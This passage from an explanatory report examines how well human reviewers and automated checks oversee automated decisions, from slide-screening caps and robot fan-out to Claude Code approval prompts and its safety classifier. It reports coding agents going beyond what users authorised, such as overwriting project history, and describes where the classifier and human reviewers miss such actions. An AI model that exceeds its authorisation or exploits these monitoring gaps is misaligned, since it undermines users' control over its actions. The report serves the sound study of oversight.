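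Elish's cases are histories of famous accidents, so they can't show how often people blame the wrong person. But the same mechanism is easy to recognise in an office. If the insurer makes its ten reviewers sign off all 10,000 claims at 25 seconds each, every wrong decision will have a reviewer's name on it. An investigator who opens the log will see that someone with full authority approved the error, but will have to look elsewhere to learn how little time that person had.

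Green proposes moving the main safeguard to before an algorithm is used, an approach he calls institutional oversight, rather than simply dropping human oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or suits the task badly, the agency could not use it, even with a reviewer. The agency would then submit its justification for democratic review, and could not start using the algorithm until it had approval.

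Directive 3000.09 resembles half of Green's proposal, since officials must examine a weapon before anyone uses it, but the public has no part in that review. Green's proposal is also meant for governments, and a private insurer has no comparable process of democratic approval. Even a strict review before launch cannot reopen a person's wrongly refused claim a year later.

### The case for keeping the duties

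That individual claim is the best reason to keep a duty of human review. Someone has to be able to review it and change the outcome, and an organisation under pressure to save money may not provide such a person voluntarily. Legal authority also protects reviewers against their own managers. The Polish advisers whose superiors discouraged overrides would have been in a stronger position if a law had required their employer to give them real authority.

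In its 2025 report, the EDPS accepts much of the critics' diagnosis. It warns that adding a person is unlikely, by itself, to prevent harmful outcomes and must not become a way to deflect accountability. It would therefore make the duty more demanding. The person needs enough time to react and an interface that allows timely intervention. The system should detect cases outside its competence, then halt or hand them over. It should also supply a rationale and a confidence score, though the tests of confidence described earlier suggest that many such scores would be unreliable. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should supervise the system as if it decided alone. This extends reasoning close to that in the SCHUFA case from the law to management.

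Sterz and colleagues, whose definition of oversight the EDPS adopts, reduced the requirements to four in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). An overseer needs causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Most of the statutes concentrate on causal power, and an organisation could grant every power in Article 14 and still fail on the other three requirements. A rushed reviewer lacks access to the relevant knowledge, a tired one may lack self-control, and one whose manager counts only cleared files may lose the right intentions.

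This position is compatible with Green's. He might think the list only shows how many conditions human oversight must meet to work, but he also proposes that agencies provide evidence that their oversight does work. A legislator could keep the duty of human review but not count it as a safeguard until the organisation has measured which errors its reviewers catch.

Institutional bodies also need authority. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS recounts that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Under Green's proposal, Ofqual could not have used the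 algorithm until its justification had passed public review.

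## Where have limits on a reviewer's workload been put in numbers?

The laws on automated decisions let organisations decide how much a reviewer can handle. United States law does set a numerical limit for one group of medical workers, cytotechnologists, who examine cells from the cervix under a microscope for cancer or changes that could become cancer. Most slides are normal, and a screener who misses an abnormal one may delay a patient's treatment by years. Engineers have also tried to calculate how many robots, drones or driverless cars one person can supervise, and a few companies have disclosed how they staff such work.

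### A legal cap of 100 slides a day

In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide and let them read far too many, causing the screeners to miss cancers. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which required a limit on the number of slides a person may screen in 24 hours and random re-checks of slides that screeners had called normal.

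The resulting regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, bars anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours, however many laboratories they work for. A person who reads the full 100 must spend at least eight hours on them. The limit falls in proportion for shorter shifts, so someone who screens for four hours may read 50. At the maximum rate, a reader has an average of 4.8 minutes per slide, including breaks and paperwork.

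Roberson (2012), in a comment to a federal advisory committee, quotes the regulation as calling the daily cap of 100 slides "an absolute maximum number of slides", which laboratories must not use as a performance target. A supervisor must set each screener's limit from that person's results and reassess it at least every six months. Federal guidance rejects a single limit for a whole laboratory, because some people can't read 100 slides accurately. Inspectors have cited a laboratory for failing to set personal limits, reassess them and reduce them for short shifts.

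New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), lists a stricter maximum in its proposed standards: 80 gynecologic slides over at least eight hours. That is six minutes a slide, the same time the invented insurer allows for a careful check.

Laboratories must also have someone re-check at least 10 percent of the cases that screeners call negative before reporting the results. The sample combines random cases with cases from higher-risk patients. New York's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed counting these checks towards the re-checker's own daily limit. Ten screeners who each read 100 slides would then create almost a full day's work for an eleventh person.

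Even so, the re-checks are a weak measure of any one screener's accuracy. Suppose five of a screener's 100 daily slides are abnormal and the screener catches 90 percent of them, missing one every two days. A perfect re-check of a random tenth of the negatives would find about six misses in six months. For a screener who caught only 85 percent, it would find about nine, a difference that chance could easily produce. Adding higher-risk patients to the sample should raise the number of misses found. Laboratories also find misses by looking back through up to five years of a patient's negative slides when she turns out to have a serious abnormality.

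### Counting slides that a computer has pre-screened

Imaging computers make a screener's workload harder to count. They scan a slide and select small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to examine. If the screener sees nothing abnormal in those fields, the case can be reported as negative without anyone looking at the rest of the slide.

*Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a 2010 article in the College of American Pathologists' magazine *CAP Today*, reported how two federal agencies and the college had agreed to count such slides. A slide counts as half if the screener reviews only the selected fields, and as one and a half if the screener then examines the whole slide by hand. A screener who never needed the full examination could therefore review 200 slides in eight hours, at 2.4 minutes each. If one slide in five needed it, the limit would be about 142.

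Weighting slides by the work they take makes more sense than counting each as one. But it gives screeners who are under pressure to clear slides a reason to avoid full examinations, since each one uses as much of the daily allowance as two more pre-screened slides. Similarly, reviewers in Bartolucci and Vivo's model check less when other work is waiting.

Another article in CAP Today, which cites a review by Renshaw and Elsheikh of workload and screening sensitivity, concludes that screeners with heavier workloads are less accurate and miss more abnormalities. Imaging helps them find abnormal cells, but the faster they screen, the more of that benefit they lose. According to the article, 100 slides a day is too many for most people who use the two main imaging systems. It argues that limits should account for time at the microscope, data entry and breaks, and should not be extrapolated from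 other figures.

If accuracy falls steadily as workload rises, no particular number separates safe screening from unsafe screening. Lowering the cap from 100 slides to 80 would reduce missed abnormalities but cost more, and lowering it to 60 would reduce them further at still higher cost. Technology also changes how demanding a given limit is. Roberson, who asked for more flexible rules, pointed out that the 100-slide limit predates automated screening and much of the data entry that screeners now do. Automated screening could justify a higher limit, but extra data entry could justify a lower one because it leaves less time for the microscope.

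### How many machines can one person supervise?

A cap on slides works because every slide needs attention once. A robot needs attention repeatedly, at moments that depend on what happens to it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to calculate how many robots one person can run. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. The number of robots, which they call fan-out, is

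fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If a machine runs unattended for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of help, one operator can handle 11 machines. While one machine runs, the operator has time to help the ten others for two minutes each.

One person can handle more robots if the robots are more independent or the interface is faster. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment in which Crandall had people do mental arithmetic while steering a robot. They completed many more sums when the robot did more of the driving itself. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, to work out when an operator can use that free time to run more robots. In remote driving, neglect time is close to zero, so one person can handle only one vehicle.

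In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten hidden targets. Each participant had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were active on average. They ran the trials as races with cash prizes because some paid participants in earlier sessions had made little effort.

| Robot's response to an obstacle | Robots kept active, crowded maze | Less crowded maze | Crowded maze, smaller display |
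|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way around it | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

Participants could run more robots when the robots were cleverer or the maze was easier, and fewer when the display forced them to scroll. With the larger display, the effort per robot was about the same for all three types, as the formula predicts for an unchanged interface. (The researchers calculated that effort from the formula itself, since they couldn't observe how long people spent thinking.)

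Other results show why the formula tends to overestimate how many robots one person can handle. When the researchers slowed down the bouncing robots, each person kept more of them active, but each robot took up to 40 percent more effort. Olsen and Wood suspect that people needed longer to decide which robot to help next and to recall what it had been doing. People also stepped in before a robot got stuck, either because they saw a dead end ahead or because they didn't trust the robot, so its neglect time in use was shorter than in tests without a user. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the formula also ignores false alarms.

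### Machines that wait for attention

The formula also assumes that the operator responds the moment a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that the machine waits (WT):

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If the machine in the earlier example waits three minutes on average before anyone attends to it, the limit falls from 11 to 5. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem.

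To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits that occurred because the operator hadn't noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the predicted limit by 36 to 67 percent, which would cut a limit of 11 machines to between four and seven.

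Even in the most automated version, where the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, the predicted limit fell by 36 percent. In another version, the computer highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Some operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The waits came from a test with four drones and would probably be longer with more.

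An insurer that times only its queue would likewise miss the days during which a wrong claim that nobody escalated remains in effect.

### Is there a ceiling at 70 percent?

Under the basic formula, the operator is always busy. In the example, each machine takes two minutes of the operator's time out of every 22, so 11 machines take all of it. Several researchers have concluded that people should be busy no more than about 70 percent of the time, which would allow seven machines.

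Lee, Kolling and Lewis trace the 70 percent utilisation threshold to research on air traffic control in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*. In 1978 Schmidt used a queueing model and simulations to show that delays grew rapidly as controllers' utilisation rose from 65 to 75 percent. In 2007 Cummings and Guerlain reported a similar figure from a simulation in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse on three measures and were significantly less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain proposed 70 percent as a general threshold for predicting staffing needs, and a later drone study found the same effect.

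Part of Schmidt's result would occur even if controllers never got tired or confused, because waits in any queue grow steeply as utilisation rises. The Navy study is better evidence that people perform worse when they are busier, but its participants had to act before a missile's time ran out. Neither study shows that people who read files at their own pace make more mistakes once utilisation reaches 70 percent.

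Lee and colleagues' own data show no sudden drop. They asked 28 people without air traffic experience to set the speed of simulated aircraft so that none came too close to another. The fitted probability of error was

0.235 + 0.136 × utilisation

or about 28 percent at a utilisation of one third, 33 percent at 70 percent and 36 percent at 90 percent. The errors also didn't build up from one work period to the next. But the researchers measured utilisation over periods of up to four and a half minutes, starting afresh at each break, and every complete period averaged about 90 percent. Their experiment therefore can't show what happens to someone who is busy for 70 or 90 percent of an eight-hour day.

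Too little work can also cause mistakes. In Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), experienced drivers watched simulated self-driving cars and decided when a standby driver should step in. They did best with about five cars. Their performance was steady up to seven and much worse at nine, but some people with only three cars called for help too often. A low limit meant to improve the catch rate might therefore lead to more false alarms.

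### What robotaxi companies disclose

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has far more than five cars per remote assistance agent, but its agents answer requests from the cars rather than watch them. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, it sends a request, and whichever qualified agent is free answers it.

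The ratio is only a rough guide to the agents' workload, because not every car is on the road at once. Waymo has 70 agents on duty at all times, which adds up to about 706,000 minutes of work a week. Its cars make over 400,000 paid trips a week, so that averages less than two minutes of an agent's time per trip, including time spent waiting for requests or dealing with collisions.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate the workload more precisely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) records that all seven refused to disclose how often those staff intervene. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only offer advice and that a truck must be able to pull over safely if no one answers. Waymo treated its official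 ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, and none of the seven letters included a maximum number of vehicles or requests per person.

The companies were more open about working hours. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of available cars, adds staff or moves requests to another centre. This protects staff from overload more directly than a fixed ratio of cars to staff, because it still works when cars need more help than usual. Zoox didn't disclose the workload at which it steps in.

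### Remote advice and remote driving

Most of the companies distinguish between advising a car and driving it. An adviser might suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car's own system controls whether and how the car follows it. A remote driver controls the steering and speed directly. Tesla permits remote driving as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour, and its operators can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped.

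A remote driver depends much more on a fast connection than someone who only advises the car. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no research or federal standard establishes a safe delay for advice. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines.

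Bad advice can still cause a dangerous manoeuvre, although the companies assured Markey that their cars would reject unsafe suggestions. According to his report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. A car requests help when its software is uncertain, which is probably also when the software is least able to detect bad advice.

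Rules on remote assistance for autonomous vehicles vary by country. The United States has no federal standards. In March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey urged safety officials to investigate (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). His bill would cover where operators work, connection delays, qualifications and reporting, but the announcement mentions no workload limit (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human supervisor who can switch a vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the licensing of companies that run vehicles without a driver. Neither law sets the number of vehicles per person.

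Some regulators have capped the number of drones or driverless vehicles one person can handle. US rules for small drones allow a pilot to fly only one at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three driverless vehicles and later relaxed the rule, according to a commentary republished by Human Progress (2026).

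### What an insurer could borrow

None of these numbers applies directly to insurance claims. Fan-out suits AI systems that stop and request help, such as a software agent that works for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of someone's attention. It leaves out confident errors, which trigger no request for help, so an insurer that used the formula to set staffing would still need other people to look for them.

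Cervical screening is closer to that search, because screeners look for problems that nothing has flagged. But a screener working without an imaging computer examines the cells directly and has no machine's conclusion to agree with. Abnormal slides are also far more common than the insurer's wrong claims, which are one in a thousand, so a laboratory can learn more about each screener's catch rate from the same number of checks.

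The insurer could copy how laboratories set limits: a personal maximum based on measured performance, a minimum period over which the work must be spread, regular reassessment, and a count that gives harder cases more weight. If a standard claim takes six minutes, a simple one could count as half and a complicated one as one and a half. A reviewer's 420 minutes would then cover 40 simple and 30 complicated claims, equal to 65 standard ones, with 30 minutes left over. The insurer would have to reduce the rest of a reviewer's workload whenever a claim that looked simple turned out to need more time, so that the limit didn't discourage thorough checks.

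A 70 percent ceiling would limit each reviewer to 49 standard claims a day, so the insurer would need 13 reviewers instead of ten to check the 600 claims that its risk score selects. The extra expense could be worthwhile for urgent claims, where delay does harm, but the evidence for the ceiling comes from tasks that required quick reactions. For claims that can wait until the afternoon, the insurer would do better to place seeded errors among the files and compare catch rates at 40, 50, 60 and 70 claims a day. With only a few seeded errors at each level, it would need to run the comparison for months or pool the results of all ten reviewers.

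## Do people still catch errors after many approvals?

Limiting reviewers' workload helps only if they notice errors when they have enough time. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the Second World War. They have found that attention fades during long periods of monitoring, that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and that people who work with a reliable machine are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust its output too much. Recent studies have looked for the same problems in people who supervise AI agents.

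### Attention during a long watch

During World War II, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that the psychologist Norman Mackworth used to study the problem. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report each skip.

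*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on tank crews and similar teams, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual decline came within the first 15 minutes. A half-hour break fully restored performance. Performance also rose sharply when a telephone message urged participants to try harder, but warning them about a supposed danger period made no difference.

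Bainbridge relied on these early experiments, but studies of more demanding tasks have had mixed results. When people had to watch three displays at once, their performance began to decline almost immediately. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed signals throughout, so a steady catch rate can still be low.

Reviewers can take as long as they need over an insurance claim, unlike a skipped step, which is visible for only a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for breast screening, where radiologists can look at an image for as long as they like. Their task is difficult because only three or four of every 1,000 women screened have cancer.

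### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared half of the time and 30 percent when they appeared 1 percent of the time, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists and airport security officers.

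Researchers analyse such results with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing something. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell a target from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. In the standard model,

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0 catches 84 percent of errors and wrongly flags 16 percent of correct decisions. If the same reviewer raises the criterion to 1, false alarms fall to about 2 percent, but the catch rate falls to 50 percent.

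People miss more targets when targets are rare. This prevalence effect comes mainly from a greater readiness to answer "absent". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, this readiness rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift was about as large in professionals as in novices.

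Some of this caution is sensible. At the insurer, one claim in 1,000 is wrong. A reviewer who flagged 16 percent of correct claims would raise about 160 false alarms for every error in the pile. In the standard model, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln(β) / d′, where β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

and p is the share of decisions that are wrong. With the earlier figures of €2,000 for a missed error and €500 for wrongly changing a correct decision, β is about 250. For the reviewer with a d′ of 2, the cheapest criterion is about 2.8, which gives a catch rate of only 4 percent. If a more thorough check raised d′ to 4, the cheapest criterion would catch 73 percent. A reviewer who approves almost everything may therefore be responding reasonably to weak evidence, and telling that person to be more suspicious would mostly produce false alarms.

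The laboratory results may exaggerate the effect in the workplace. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that nothing was there. Reviewers seldom get feedback this quickly. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which could indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had enough data to include.

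Most of the experiments, however, used targets that appeared 2 to 5 percent of the time, far more often than the insurer's errors. Better evidence on very rare targets comes from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. These frequencies are for particular items, so a reviewer who often sees arithmetic mistakes could still miss a kind of error that appears once in several years.

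A newer experiment suggests a different explanation, that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10 percent of the displays for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and this accounted for most of the prevalence effect in the majority of the analyses.

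The two explanations are hard to tell apart because someone who stops paying attention reports fewer targets and also raises fewer false alarms. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, notes that this pattern looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. The difference matters to an employer because a break might restore a reviewer's attention but wouldn't give them a reason to flag more claims.

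### Agreeing with a system that is usually right

In most of these experiments, people searched without help, but the insurer's reviewers start with the AI system's answer, which adds the risk of automation bias. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that people monitor a reliable system less and may defer to its recommendation instead of seeking independent evidence. How much they rely on the system depends on their trust in it, their workload and its past reliability. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both tendencies and explained them through attention.

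An AI system might refuse an insurance claim and cite an exclusion in the policy. A reviewer may look up the clause, find that it exists and approve the refusal without asking whether it applies to the case. The reviewer has then checked only what the AI system cited. Doctors also sometimes accept wrong AI advice.

Reviewers can get worse at catching errors when the AI system improves, because they have more reason to trust it and see fewer errors to keep them alert.

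### A dangerous command among routine approvals

An approval prompt pauses an AI agent so a person can decide whether to allow its next action. Few of these requests involve dangerous actions, the agent has already chosen what to do, and the person presses the same button repeatedly.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people review such prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text was different.

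Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The published totals show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

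The testers would have added very little as a second check after the classifier. They stopped six of the 116 commands it let through, about 5 percent. Together, they and the classifier would have caught 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone.

Refusals also became less common as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's results stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

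Fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result, because people let through about 83 percent of the commands even early in a session. Limiting them to a few dozen prompts would have left most of the problem unsolved.

A similar decline would change the best policy for the insurer. Careful checks of 700 claims catch 0.63 errors a day, so a 25-second glance at all 10,000 catches more errors only if its catch rate exceeds about 6 percent. Glancing would catch 1.7 errors a day at a 17 percent catch rate, but 0.5 at 5 percent. A reviewer who spends 25 seconds on each claim reaches the fiftieth after 21 minutes, and most of the day's claims come later. The real figures could be quite different because insurance claims differ from computer commands.

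### What users do in their own projects

Claude Code users refuse 3 percent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 39 percent of plans that users reject, where a plan describes what the agent intends to do before it starts.

The contrast suggests that people can review an AI system's proposals critically when the proposals are meaningful. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they see a danger, so the two percentages don't measure the same kind of vigilance. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Most permission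 prompts concern decisions about how to do it.

There are also many more of them. In the same study, a typical session had about four user instructions, and each set off around ten actions. That makes roughly 40 actions a session, though some, such as reading a file, need no approval.

Many people have stopped answering the prompts individually. As of June 2026, about half of regular Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

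Anthropic also compared harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. An AI model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions that used the classifier.

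This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged many harmless sessions in which the classifier had blocked something, the classifier's percentage would look better than it should.

The experiment has limits. A command that would be alarming on a company's live system may seem harmless in someone else's test environment, and testers with nothing to lose had less reason to read closely. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it benefits if customers let its agent work longer without interruption. Still, these limits seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 14 and 89 percent.

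Despite this result, Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The advice may be reasonable because an engineer who reviews one planned change to a familiar database knows more and has more at stake than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. The study did not measure how many errors such an engineer would catch.

### How the classifier decides, and what it misses

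According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated check skips some actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project. For the rest, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. Human reviewers generally don't have this protection against persuasive explanations.

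The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage tends to block actions, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one blocked. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
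| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of misses. A human reviewer makes the same trade-off by raising the criterion, but in the second stage an engineer can set it deliberately and it doesn't drift during the day. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

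In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier might treat that as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would not make that mistake if they read the approval prompt, because they know what they meant.

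Anthropic wrote in the same article that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. Anthropic's later experiment doesn't contradict this, because it compared the classifier with typical reviewers. The disagreement over whether to replace approval prompts is therefore partly about whether to compare the classifier with careful reviewers or typical ones. A policy for a whole workforce should assume typical reviewers unless the employer has evidence that its staff do better.

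If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for manual approval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, three blocks in a row would rarely happen by chance, so these requests arrive when something unusual is going on. The user therefore has more reason to look closely at them than at the fiftieth routine prompt.

### From approving to interrupting

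People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of them. Among those with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

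Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, the first method is a gate and the second is a switch.

That reading is plausible, but the data do not show whether experienced users catch more errors. Someone who must approve each action can correct the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. After switching to automatic approval, they would interrupt more often even if they paid no more attention. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of cases). In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

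More complex work can get less human attention. Across other products built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent of those on highly complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each one less practical. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

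### Confident reviewers who miss the defect

A person can also examine an AI system's work for several minutes and still miss what is wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks. For two others, its code had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. For the remaining two, the code had a defect that the check did not detect. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

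Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They readily identified the visible ones, but the paper gives no percentage for those. A direct comparison would mean little anyway, because participants had to get the code past the check before handing it in.

One silent defect was in a program that added up a gym member's bill. It ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. To expose the mistake, a participant could enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal anything. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

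| How the attempt ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

People did some checking of their own in more than 90 percent of these tasks. Most of those who failed had checked the wrong place or checked too generally. An employer that measured only whether reviewers opened the file and ran a test would have recorded nearly all of them as diligent.

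Participants' average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the silent defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After seeing their results halfway through, they fixed 51 percent of the silent defects, up from 28 percent, but their confidence hardly changed.

Skill probably mattered more to these misses than the rarity of defects or a long run of approvals. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though the groups had only six and seven people. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Defects were not rare, since a third of the tasks contained a silent one, and six tasks were too few for a long run of approvals.

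Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so the figures don't prove that slower checking catches more errors.

An obvious failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a reviewer who sees one error every 14 working days would get little lasting benefit from seeing it.

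The tasks were short and artificial. Success rates ranged from 8 percent for one defect to 75 percent for another, so the 39 percent average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

### When reviewing more lets more danger through

If reviewers' attention wears out, sending them an extra decision could do harm by leaving less attention for the next one. Turan's simulation shows how this could happen if real reviewers tire the way the simulated ones do.

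Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and judged 83 of them too dangerous to run without approval. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, who recognised a dangerous one with probability

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

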